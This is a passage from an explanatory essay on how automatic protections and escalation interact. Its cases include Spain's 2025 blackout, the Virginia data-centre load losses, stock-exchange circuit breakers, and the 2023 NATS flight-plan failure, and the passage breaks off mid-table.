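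The load-shedding scheme worked as its designers intended, and in an ordinary shortage of generation it might have saved the grid. But customers' motors absorb reactive power, and the current they draw makes transmission lines absorb more. Disconnecting customers therefore raised the voltage, and more generators tripped, which lowered the frequency again and triggered more load shedding. According to Red Eléctrica, this spread the voltage problem from the south, where most of the early trips had occurred, to the north.

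Disconnecting either customers or generators would have made the overvoltage worse. To lower the voltage, the grid had to absorb more reactive power, and it had unused shunt reactors that could do so. ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had switched some reactors off during the earlier swings and had to reconnect them by hand. They began at 12:22 but could not connect enough before the collapse. Red Eléctrica had also asked for a gas-fired power station in the south to start up, which would have taken an hour and a half.

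Slowing protection down or requiring human approval is therefore not always safer. A reactor that switches on at high voltage lowers the voltage for its neighbours, so the case for automating it is much stronger than the case for automatically disconnecting a plant. EPRI reports that the French grid operator has automated about half of its reactors and capacitors. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

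Automatic reactors can still pull the voltage too low if too many switch on at once. Designers can give them different delays, so that each one responds to the voltage after the earlier ones have switched on. The ENTSO-E panel recommends automating Spain's reactors and having generators adjust how much reactive power they absorb to the voltage wherever possible.

Delaying plants' protection and speeding up the reactors work best together. If nothing lowers the voltage during a ten-second delay, the plant may still trip, and its equipment will have been under strain for longer.

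### The rule that counted three dips in Virginia

When the grid voltage dips, a data centre's uninterruptible power supply switches the computers to a battery almost instantly, and a generator takes over if the grid doesn't recover. After a brief dip, many battery systems return to grid power automatically, but systems that use a flywheel and a diesel engine usually need someone to switch them back.

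Some data centres also count voltage dips, and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The site then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. This is reasonable for one building, because repeated dips may mean that the supply is about to fail, and each transfer puts some strain on the equipment.

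Utilities have their own rule that produces repeated voltage dips. Many line faults are temporary, such as a lightning strike or a branch that falls clear, so a tripped line usually reconnects automatically after a short pause. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips and the line trips again. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230 kV line in Virginia against lightning failed and caused a permanent fault. The line was set to try to reconnect three times at each end.

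| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 milliseconds | The lightning protection fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 milliseconds | Both ends reconnect together |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 milliseconds | One end reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 milliseconds | The other end reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 milliseconds | One end makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 milliseconds | The other end makes its last attempt |

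The line's protection cleared the fault correctly each time. But at the third voltage dip, when the voltage had been low for a total of only 166 milliseconds, about 1,260 MW of data-centre demand disconnected and stayed off for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, which raised the voltage to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off capacitors to bring it down.

The three dips came from one broken device and a reconnection schedule that the utility had chosen in advance, so counting them did not provide independent evidence that the supply was failing. A counter that grouped dips from the same reconnection sequence would have treated them as one event.

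Different settings would also have avoided the latch. No 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would not have transferred the site. Neither would a counter that required three dips within 15 seconds. The utility could instead have waited more than a minute before the attempt that caused the third dip, although customers would then wait longer for power when a fault had already cleared. Any of these fixes requires the data centre and the utility to know each other's settings.

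### The second wave in July 2026

A similar event in Virginia in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW. The largest so far came at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when part of a conductor pulled free on another 230 kV line in the area served by Dominion, the local utility. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents Dominion's timeline and preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States.

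The line tripped, immediately tried to reconnect and tripped again. It then tried again about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, almost exactly the same schedule as in 2024. Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW of demand three seconds after the attempt at 21 seconds. This loss is consistent with rules that count dips, but the preliminary findings do not establish how many sites used such rules. Another 1,099 MW disconnected about a minute after the first loss.

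PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage that the first one caused. If that is right, each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of another 0.37 megawatts. The true figure could be lower, because the last two attempts to reconnect the line came 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, and the voltage dips they caused may have disconnected some of the sites.

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM puts the net loss at about 3,800 MW and Dominion puts it at 3,869 MW. The preliminary findings do not explain the difference. By PJM's figures, its system lost nearly 4% of its total demand.

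The disturbance died out, whereas at a constant ratio of 0.37, further waves would have removed about another 650 MW. Some capacitors disconnected automatically at high voltage, which lowered the voltage, and operators took further steps. Nearby generators also automatically absorbed more reactive power, unlike many in Spain. The frequency rose by less than 0.1 hertz, and PJM restored the required balance between generation and demand within nine minutes. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

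The outcome was mild, but PJM had little control over how much demand disconnected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the line's protection had cleared the fault normally and that the data centres "are disconnecting too early".

### Why sensible settings act together

Suppose a region has 100 data centres of 40 MW each, and each transfers to backup unnecessarily on one day in 100. If they do so independently, the grid loses an average of 40 MW of demand a day, and more than five sites transfer on the same day only about once in five years. If all 100 respond to the same dips in the same way, each owner's record is unchanged, but the grid loses all 4,000 MW at once on one day in 100.

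Virginia resembled the second case because its data centres are close together, so a single fault lowers the voltage at many of them, and because their settings are alike. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an engineer who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon, says companies copied reference designs from one campus to the next. It describes each data centre as, in effect, a protection system with thousands of devices that nobody has coordinated with the utility's own system.

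Wind and solar plants had the same problem earlier. Their makers set them to disconnect during small disturbances, which did little harm while there were few such plants. In 2019, PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for keeping new plants connected.

### The case for disconnecting early

Equipment owners have good reasons to be cautious. High voltage can damage insulation and electronics, and the owner of a solar plant pays for repairs, but the benefit of staying connected goes mostly to others. The Amazon engineer writes in Power Magazine that, for data centres, "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything".

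The rule for choosing between two actions shows why such an owner picks a very low threshold. Suppose an unnecessary transfer costs the owner $1,000 in fuel and wear, and an interruption to the computers costs $10 million. Transferring is then worthwhile if the chance that the dip will become an outage is more than one in 10,000. If each transfer also imposes $100,000 of risk and expense on the rest of the grid, the threshold should rise to about one in 100. The owner has no reason to count that $100,000 unless a rule or a contract requires it.

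Staying connected also costs money. Owners would have to let disturbances reach further into their buildings, install recorders, share their settings with grid planners and test the site with the computers running. Some equipment needs new firmware or a redesign that could take years, and the engineer concedes that some existing equipment cannot stay connected at all. A rule that ignored these limits could force owners to either break it or risk their equipment.

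But the owner can avoid much of this conflict by protecting the computers without keeping the site off the grid. Batteries can carry the computers through a 60-millisecond voltage dip, and the site can draw grid power again as soon as the voltage recovers. The grid then loses the demand for less than a second instead of for hours. Most of the harm in 2024 came from the latch, which kept sites off the grid after the voltage had recovered.

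### Staying connected through a disturbance

Ride-through means staying connected during a limited disturbance. A ride-through curve sets out how long equipment must stay connected at each voltage. The required time is longer for small deviations than for large ones, because large ones cause damage sooner. The Spanish limits of an hour at 440 kV and a brief period at up to 480 kV are two points on such a curve. Outside the curve, the owner may disconnect the equipment but does not have to.

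Suppose a curve required data centres to ride through dips to 20% of normal voltage for up to 150 milliseconds. It would have covered all six dips in 2024, since the voltage never fell below 25% of normal and no dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds. A site that could ride through each dip on its own might still disconnect at the third because its counter had reached its limit. A useful rule must therefore cover repeated dips and specify how soon demand must return.

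Delays serve a related purpose. On a well-coordinated line, the relay nearest a fault acts first, and those further away wait briefly and act only if it fails. A data centre can likewise switch to its batteries at once but wait for the line's normal reconnection sequence to finish before committing to hours on generators. The batteries must hold enough charge to last through the sequence, which took 82 seconds in the 2024 event.

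Giving devices different thresholds or delays, which engineers call staggering, helps most when each action reduces the original problem. In ordinary load shedding, for example, the first stage may restore the frequency so that the next stage doesn't have to act. If each trip makes the disturbance worse, staggering can turn one sudden loss into a chain of smaller ones, which is better only if automatic equipment or operators can stop the chain before it finishes. In Spain, plants tripped at different moments, but the reactors were too slow to act between trips.

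In the cascade model, staggered thresholds reduce the number of devices close to tripping at any one voltage, while automatic reactors and voltage control reduce the effect of each trip. Halving both would cut r from 1.2 to 0.3. An operator could also cap how much may disconnect at once, as some computing networks do for automated interventions, but grid devices often act too fast to exchange signals first.

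Reconnection needs limits too. If 3,800 MW of demand returned at once, frequency and voltage would drop. Spread evenly over 30 minutes, the same demand would add about 127 MW a minute, which generators can follow more easily. Recharging batteries add to the demand. NERC recommends that agreements with large customers specify how fast they may return. ENTSO-E's panel found that uncontrolled reconnection of solar plants after a blackout could destabilise the small sections of grid that operators were trying to restart, so these plants need similar rules.

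### New rules in Texas, the United States and Ireland

Texas was the first US state to act. According to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026), the Texas grid has had more than 25 incidents in which between 100 and 450 MW of demand from large computing loads disappeared. On 9 July 2026, the state's utility commission approved ride-through requirements from ERCOT, which operates most of the grid. They took effect on 1 August.

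An earlier case in Texas suggests that changing settings can work. Owens, the founder of an energy data platform, writes in an opinion piece that a large industrial site on the Gulf Coast repeatedly cut its demand by about 400 to 700 MW after nearby faults between 2020 and 2023. ERCOT reported that the site rode through disturbances better after its owner changed the settings of its motor drives and internal controls.

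ERCOT also gives owners a reason to document what their equipment can do. If a site's settings are uncertain, planners should assume that it disconnects when the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect during the simulation. Every dip in the 2024 Virginia event would have disconnected a site modelled this way. Owners who can show that their equipment performs better get a more favourable model, which may make it easier to connect a new site.

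Federal rules are following more slowly. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert, which is not an enforceable standard, calling for better models, monitoring and protection of large computing sites. On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further work by 1 March 2027. Wharton reports that the first standards will cover connection requirements and the data that owners must supply, including data on how their sites trip and recover. They will not cover minimum ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

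It was also unclear in August which sites the federal standards would cover. Wharton gave a draft threshold of 50 MW for sites connected at 100 kV or more, while the commentary in Power Magazine gave 20 MW at 60 kV. The lower threshold would cover many smaller sites, which matters because a grid can lose as much demand from 100 sites of 30 MW as from ten of 300 MW if they all respond to the same dip.

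Owens lists four events in Ireland between January 2022 and May 2025 in which data centres cut demand by 74, 204, 321 and 387 MW. The Irish grid operators' proposal deals most directly with the latch. It would let a data centre switch to backup power during a dip but generally require it to restore at least 90% of its earlier demand within 500 milliseconds of the fault clearing and the voltage recovering. Regulators were still considering the proposal in August 2026. A site that latched onto its generators for hours after three brief dips would fail this requirement, while one that used its batteries for each dip and then returned to the grid could meet it without exposing its computers to the fault.

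## Pausing a whole flow and restarting it: stock exchange circuit breakers

A stock exchange, unlike a power grid, can stop while its operators find out what went wrong. If prices move too far or too fast, rules called circuit breakers stop all trading in one share, or in the whole market, for a set time. Most circuit breakers impose holds rather than blocks.

Stopping all payments is usually a mistake. A bank that suspects one £9,000 transfer gains nothing by stopping a million others. But if an error in the bank's records changed the account numbers of thousands of recipients, each payment might look normal on its own, so the bank should stop all payments until it has corrected the records.

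An exchange is often in this second position, because all its traders rely on the same prices. A false price can lead a fund to miscalculate the value of its holdings, prompt a lender to demand more collateral and trigger automatic sell orders. If the exchange stopped only the order that caused the false price, other traders would keep acting on that price.

A halt gives people time to check whether a price is real and gives buyers time to return. Suppose someone wants to sell 10,000 shares at once, and buyers are waiting to take 2,000 at $40 and 2,000 more at each dollar below that. Without a halt, the last shares sell at $36, a fall of 10%. If new buyers willing to pay $40 arrive at a rate of 1,000 shares a second, an eight-second pause lets the whole order sell at $40. If buyers are staying away because the company's factory has burned down, the pause does not help, and trading should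 restart at a lower price.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes investors as already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The regulators' final report, published that September, says the investor's program had sold about 35,000 of a planned 75,000 contracts by 2:45. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

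Many investors leave stop-loss orders with an exchange to sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level. In a thin market, each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and start a cascade. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had software that paused trading before the waiting stop-loss orders could execute if they would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points. It paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and the price rose when trading resumed.

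CME Group, which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders until buyers returned. The company has an interest in that account, and a single recovery is not enough to establish that the pause caused it. But the explanation fits the evidence, because the market had run out of buy orders and computers can place new ones in well under five seconds.

The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. The final report traces this partly to pauses that trading firms had built into their own systems. A firm that continuously offers to buy and sell shares will lose money quickly if its data are wrong, so its software stops trading after an extreme price move until staff have checked the data and the firm's risks. Many firms' systems stopped at about the same time that afternoon.

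Each firm had good reason to stop trading, just as the data centres in Virginia had good reason to switch to backup power. But when a firm pauses on its own, the market loses a buyer while the sellers carry on, whereas an exchange's halt stops both sides. According to the preliminary findings, about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, while some of the rest traded for as little as one cent. The buyers in those one-cent trades had posted token bids only to meet a duty to quote a price.

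The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares, while other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed. Some traders told the regulators that the slowdown had sent orders to places with even fewer buyers and had made the falls worse. Others thought it had attracted buyers. The preliminary findings did not settle the question.

### From one bad trade to a price band

The first remedy, which Moise describes in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, was a breaker that halted trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price rose or fell 10% within five minutes. It caused too many halts in large companies' shares. Erroneous trades set off some of them, since a single trade at a mistyped price could halt trading in that share for everyone.

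From 2013 a system called limit up-limit down replaced it. This system prevents trades outside a band around a reference price, which is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. During most of the day the band extends 5% above and below the reference price for large companies' shares and 10% for most others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less.

If a large company's share has a reference price of $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. A mistyped order to sell at $20 therefore executes at $38 or more, or not at all. If the lowest asking price drops to $38, and the shares offered at that price are neither bought nor withdrawn within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. It then reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands.

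Like adding up evidence over several observations, the wait keeps a momentary gap in buying from halting trading in the share. It also makes a false halt expensive to cause, because a trader who offers shares at $38 to force a pause must be ready to sell them at that price to anyone who responds during those 15 seconds.

The reference price changes only when the five-minute average has moved at least 1% away from it. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute and trades are evenly spaced, the average is about 2.5% above the latest price, and the reference price may be about 1% above the average. The total gap is less than 5%, so the share can lose 10% in ten minutes without a halt. Limit up-limit down therefore restricts how fast a price can move, and a different breaker is needed to stop a slow slide.

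Moise examined how the system worked during the market turmoil of January to April 2020. The designers meant the 15-second wait for brief shortages of buyers or sellers, and the five-minute pause for news that changed a share's value. If news had caused a pause, the price should have kept moving in the same direction afterwards, but it reversed in 76% of 311 cases among larger companies and 79% of 2,539 among the rest. Most pauses therefore seem to have followed shortages, which suggests that in a crisis 15 seconds is often too short for buyers to return.

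The reversals do not show that the pauses brought the buyers back, because prices often recover from moves far too small to halt a share. *The drift burst hypothesis* (2026) examined sudden price runs in heavily traded futures, most of them between 0.25% and 2%, and found that about two-thirds reversed. Moise also found that trading was more expensive when shares that had reached their bands went on to halt, especially for smaller companies, though this may be because shares in the worst trouble are the most likely to halt.

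### When the funds lost their anchor in August 2015

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares but trades as a single share. If the fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares in it, which pushes the two prices back together. They can do this only if they have current prices for the shares and can trade them.

By Monday 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy had caused a global sell-off. Before American exchanges opened that day, E-mini futures fell by their 5% limit and paused, according to the CFA Institute. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange then opened late because staff were opening them by hand. In the first 15 minutes of trading, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies traded at least 10% below their previous close.

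Limit up-limit down produced 1,278 halts that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds and similar products. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that 327 such products were affected. The funds became harder to value with each share they held that had no current price. If 20 of a fund's 100 equally weighted shares have no current price, and their true values could all be 10% higher or lower, the fund's value is uncertain by 2% either way. A firm that normally quotes within a few hundredths of a per cent must then widen its quotes or stop quoting, which makes a halt in the fund itself more likely.

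The consultancy Cornerstone Research examined 462 of the funds for the SEC, which published the results as *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Only 90 of the funds halted, but 50 of those halted more than four times, and one halted 11 times. (The SEC's covering memo gives 90 as the number that never halted, which Cornerstone's breakdown contradicts.) Only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds halted, compared with 23% of the least traded group.

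Missing prices cannot be the whole explanation. Two of the three large funds that track the S&P 500 stayed fairly close to the E-mini, which was trading again by then. The third, from the fund company iShares, moved far from the index and halted twice. Between the halts, the gap between its best buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times its usual size. Traders could tell roughly what the iShares fund was worth from the prices of the other two, but too few acted on the difference.

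The restart made matters worse. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most of the funds, put price collars on its reopening auctions. A collar stops an auction from setting a price too far from an earlier one. This protects people from freak prices, but the collars also kept some funds from returning to a sensible price, and SEC staff found that the auctions left many orders unfilled.

Suppose a fund worth $50 halts at $40, its reopening auction can move the price by no more than 1%, and the price band afterwards is 5%. Buyers want far more shares than sellers offer, so the auction ends at its maximum of $40.40. When trading resumes, the price rises to the top of the new band at $42.42, and 15 seconds later the fund halts again. It needs four five-minute pauses before it can trade at $50. Anyone whose stop-loss order sells between pauses gets far less than the shares are worth.

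National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) reports that SEC staff also considered the exchanges' lack of a uniform approach. In 2017 the exchanges changed how trading restarts after a pause. If buy and sell orders cannot be matched within the collar, the main exchange for that share or fund now extends the pause by five minutes and widens the collar on the side with the unmatched orders. Other exchanges must wait until the main exchange has reopened trading. A fund in the example might still be closed for 20 minutes, but nobody would sell it at $41 during that time.

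### Two triggers too close together in China

Chinese share prices fell by 45% between June and August 2015, and regulators responded with a circuit breaker for the whole market. Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe its rules in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

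The breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, a 5% fall in the index halted trading at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the fall had reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58. Investors had about 13 minutes to trade that day. The regulators suspended the breaker from the next morning, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than 10%.

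American market-wide breakers trip at 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous close, according to Shearman's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). The first two halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends trading for the day. After a first halt, American prices have to fall another 6.5% from their new level to cause a second, whereas in China a further fall of 2.1% was enough to close the market. Sellers who returned after the first Chinese halt could reasonably fear that this was their last chance to sell that day.

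The spacing between triggers mattered again in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger the 7% halt on four days but never reached the second trigger at 13%. It closed down 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March. If the second trigger had been only two percentage points below the first and had closed the market for the day, as in China, trading would have ended early on both days. Because trading resumed after each halt, people who needed cash could still sell.

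### The rush to trade before a halt

Traders' fear of being locked out by a halt can push the price towards the level that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. In a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who would otherwise have spread their sales over time sell sooner when the price nears a trigger. Their sales push the price closer to the trigger, which gives others a reason to hurry. This resembles the cascade on a power grid, although the traders react to the halt before it happens.

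*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even if every trader behaves rationally. In its model, investors disagree about what shares are worth. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford, a risk they can tolerate while they are able to sell at any moment. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it begins by selling shares to the pessimists, who will only buy at a lower price.

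As the price approaches the trigger in this model, volatility rises sharply, large falls become more likely than large rises, and trading surges. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) had already found in an early draft that having a breaker lowers prices and makes a halt more likely. These effects alone don't justify abolishing breakers, because in the published model a breaker can also make investors better off overall. This can happen when they trade mainly because of mistaken beliefs, since a halt can prevent harmful trades. When they trade mainly to share risks, a halt prevents useful trades and can leave them worse off.

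The effect is hard to measure because bad news makes prices fall quickly even without a breaker. Jian and colleagues therefore compared the four Chinese trading days with an earlier period that had no breaker but included a fall large enough to trigger one. Under the breaker, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the trigger, whereas in the earlier period the distance to the same level made no significant difference. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the trigger, but the supply of standing orders did not.

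They found no increase in volatility near the trigger, which seems to contradict the model, but their measure of volatility excluded jumps, where much of the predicted effect may have appeared. Four days is also very little data. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news in the period, whereas The Trade attributes the first day's sell-off to weak manufacturing figures. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment.

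The main evidence in favour of circuit breakers comes from the American halts of March 2020. Lawyers at Sidley (2020) judged that the breakers had worked as intended and may have prevented or delayed some panic selling. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reached a similar conclusion in 2021 and reported no significant magnet effect. But its members run the breakers or trade under them, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without a halt. Still, prices stayed above the second trigger on all four days, so there was no rapid second closure like the two in China.

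These results are compatible if the strength of the magnet effect depends on what traders lose by being locked out. A 15-minute halt is a nuisance, but an investor who can't trade for the rest of the day may be unable to repay a loan. In China, the trigger for the longer halt was also very close to the trigger for the shorter one. A designer who wants to keep the magnet effect weak should therefore set the trigger for a long halt far from the prices at which trading resumes after a shorter one.

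### Halts that interrupt genuine news

If inflation figures surprise investors, shares may really be worth 1% less than they were a second earlier, in which case a halt is a false positive. Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied this in *Breaking news*, using E-mini futures around American inflation announcements from 2020 to 2025.

Under the exchange's rules in July 2024, a move of more than 18 ticks within one second paused the contract for five seconds. A tick is a quarter of an index point, so the limit was 4.5 points, or about 0.08% with the index at 5,500. A justified fall of 1% is 55 points, about 12 times the limit. Even if traders agree at once on the new value, they have to move the price there in small steps or trigger a pause.

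Winkelmann and Yao estimated how far each announcement should have moved the price, based on how the market had responded to surprises across many announcements. They compared this estimate with how far the price had moved once it settled. Differences larger than chance could explain were rare when no breaker intervened but much more common when one did, usually because the price had moved too far.

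The breaker may have caused this overshooting, for example because traders read the halt as further bad news. But halts follow the largest surprises, and investors may overreact to those even without a halt. An estimate based mostly on ordinary announcements may also be less accurate for extreme ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence that halts fail to prevent pricing errors after real news than that halts cause them.

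The same five-second rule interrupted one of the largest rises in recent history. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, reports that the rule triggered several halts in share-index futures after President Trump announced a pause in new tariffs on 9 April 2025. The S&P 500 ended the day up 9.5%. The rise was a response to real news, so the halts did not protect anyone from a false price, but a five-second delay is a minor drawback on such a day.

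An exchange could widen its limits for a few seconds around scheduled announcements. This would not help with an unexpected tariff decision, and a real shortage of buyers during those seconds could move prices further before a halt. Winkelmann and Yao describe this as a conflict between rules that everyone can understand and prices that can respond to news without delay.

### Choosing the trigger, the length and the restart

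Among the circuit breakers in use, the longest trading halt lasts more than a thousand times as long as the shortest. *Trading halts in focus as tariff tensions spark market swings* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) describes the Indian rules.

| Breaker | Trigger | Wait first | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, July 2024 | More than 18 ticks in one second | None | 5 seconds |
| Single American shares | Orders stuck at a band, usually 5% or 10% from the recent average | 15 seconds | 5 minutes, extendable |
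| Whole American market | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | None | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of day |
| Whole Indian market, before 1 p.m. | Moves of 10%, 15% and 20% | None | 45 minutes, 1 hour 45 minutes, rest of day |
| Whole Chinese market, January 2016 | Moves of 5% and 7% | None | 15 minutes, rest of day |

The right length for a halt depends on who needs to return to the market. Trading programs can place new orders within five seconds. A person who must read an announcement and telephone a client needs minutes, and a fund that has to borrow money may need hours. If the halt is too short, trading restarts with the same people still missing, while a halt that lasts longer than they need keeps honest traders waiting needlessly and strengthens the magnet effect.

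The United States and India also accept less protection late in the day to keep short halts from lasting overnight. A 15-minute halt at 3:50 p.m. in New York, for example, would run past the 4 p.m. close. From 3:25 p.m., American rules let trading continue after falls of 7% or 13%, and only a 20% fall stops it. India similarly drops its halt for a 10% move after 2:30 p.m.

Waiting before a halt reduces false positives, but it is safe only if the exchange limits the damage in the meantime. Limit up-limit down can safely wait 15 seconds because it prevents trades outside the price band during that time. Without the band, a share could fall by half in those 15 seconds, as some did in 2010. The same combination would suit a payment system that slows suspicious traffic to a safe rate while it checks whether to stop all traffic.

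Exchanges that trade the same thing should generally stop and restart it together, or orders will move to whichever one is still open. After 2010, CME Group urged regulators to require the same price limits across all share and share-derivative markets. But stopping every related product deprives traders of prices they could use to value the halted ones. Cornerstone suggested studying whether options on a fund could keep trading during the fund's halt if other funds on the same index were still open. It also raised the possibility of exempting a fund from limit up-limit down while most of the shares it holds were trading normally.

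In August 2015 it would have been sensible to restart trading in index futures first, then shares, then the funds that hold them, so that traders had the prices they needed at each stage. An exchange can't always impose this order, because bad news about one company may keep its shares closed for hours. It could still let a fund reopen once shares making up, say, 95% of its value had current prices. If the value of the remaining 5% were uncertain by 10% either way, the fund's value would be uncertain by only 0.5%.

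A restart at a fixed time helps traders prepare, but it can reopen a market in which nobody wants to buy. China's breaker restarted trading after 15 minutes on both days. An auction that extends the pause until orders match avoids this problem but could keep a share closed indefinitely, which would turn the hold into a block. The exchange therefore needs a limit on extensions. When that limit is reached, a named official should decide whether to reopen at whatever price the auction gives or keep the share closed and tell investors why.

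## Getting a decision from a person in time: air traffic and driverless cars

An official can decide whether to reopen a market only if someone asks in time and supplies the facts. Many escalation systems do little more than send a notification. If a bank's system emails "suspicious payment, please review" to a shared inbox at 5 p.m. on a Friday, each member of the team may assume a colleague has dealt with it, and nobody can tell from the email what will happen to the payment in the meantime.

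To work, an escalation needs a named recipient with authority to act, the evidence, a deadline, and a default action for the responder to take if the deadline passes without an answer. The system would send the £9,000 transfer to the analyst on duty, and to her deputy if she didn't open the case within ten minutes. She would see the age of the recipient's account, the customer's usual payments and the reason for the alarm. She could release or refuse the payment herself, because if she had to ask a manager, the case would just wait in a second queue.

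The deadline should depend on the timing of the flow. If the seller will hold the car until 5 p.m. and calling the customer takes half an hour, the analyst has to call by 4.30. The system should pass the case to her deputy well before then.

### When nobody answers

If the analyst doesn't respond, the bank must either release the payment or refuse it. At the costs used earlier, refusing is cheaper for the alarm with an 8% chance of being true.

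But a refusal lasts until someone reverses it, and reviewers who are too busy to answer alarms are probably too busy for complaints as well. The £50 figure for the cost of a wrongful refusal may therefore be far too low. If the cost exceeds about £87, releasing the payment is the cheaper default. A designer should work out the cost of each default for a day when the team is overwhelmed, because that is when most cases will reach the default.

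Under British law, the default is to release a delayed payment after four days unless the bank has separate grounds to refuse it. This protects honest customers whose cases have been forgotten, but it also gives fraudsters a reason to flood reviewers with harmless alarms and hide a real theft among them. If the default were refusal, flooding the reviewers would block honest payments instead, which might suit a blackmailer.

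In physical systems, neither default is always safe. A driverless car that stops at the kerb harms almost nobody, but one that stops in a junction can block an ambulance. In Spain in 2025, reactors stayed off until operators switched them on by hand, and the voltage kept rising while the operators worked. The designer has to ask what gets worse while the system waits for a person to respond, and choose the default that limits it.

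### How a queue fills up

Suppose a team can handle 60 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and vary in how long they take, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average turnaround, from arrival to decision:

average turnaround in hours = 1 / (cases the team can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

| Cases arriving per hour | Average turnaround |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
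| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |

The formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer. If six people share the work and each takes six minutes over a case, the average time to an answer is about nine and a half minutes at 50 cases an hour, but it still rises steeply near full capacity. A manager who sees staff busy 98% of the time may think the team is efficient, even though a customer waits an hour for an answer.

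Now suppose that 120 cases arrive in one hour and the rate then returns to 50 an hour. The team ends the busy hour with 60 cases waiting. In each later hour it can clear only ten more cases than arrive, so the backlog lasts another six hours.

A 15-minute deadline shortens the recovery to about an hour and a half, but only because 45 cases time out. The default, rather than a person, then decides more than a third of the cases from the busy hour.

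If the alarms were unrelated, such an hour would almost never happen. With an average of 50, the hourly count would usually fall between 36 and 64. Alarms that share a cause can double the count within minutes, so a team sized for the average day plus ordinary variation will fail when they come. Adding staff helps, but if all the cases have the same cause, having one person decide them together is much quicker.

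### One flight plan on 28 August 2023

Air traffic controllers need to know each aircraft's planned route before it arrives. In Britain, software at NATS, the main air traffic control company, extracts the British part of each flight plan and passes it to the controllers. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one valid plan stopped this software and its backup within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate, and the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened.

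The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then looked for the exit point. The first two candidates were missing from the airline's original plan, so the software rejected them. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave British airspace before entering it.

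The software treated this as a sign of corrupt data and disconnected itself to protect the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. It had its own power supply and stood in a separate room, but it ran identical software on identical hardware, so it could guard against a broken machine but not a mistake in the program.

Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the software processes 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The controllers' system held four hours of data, which became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. Staff therefore used the manual terminals mainly to update flights already in the air.

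| Time | Event | Since the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop | |
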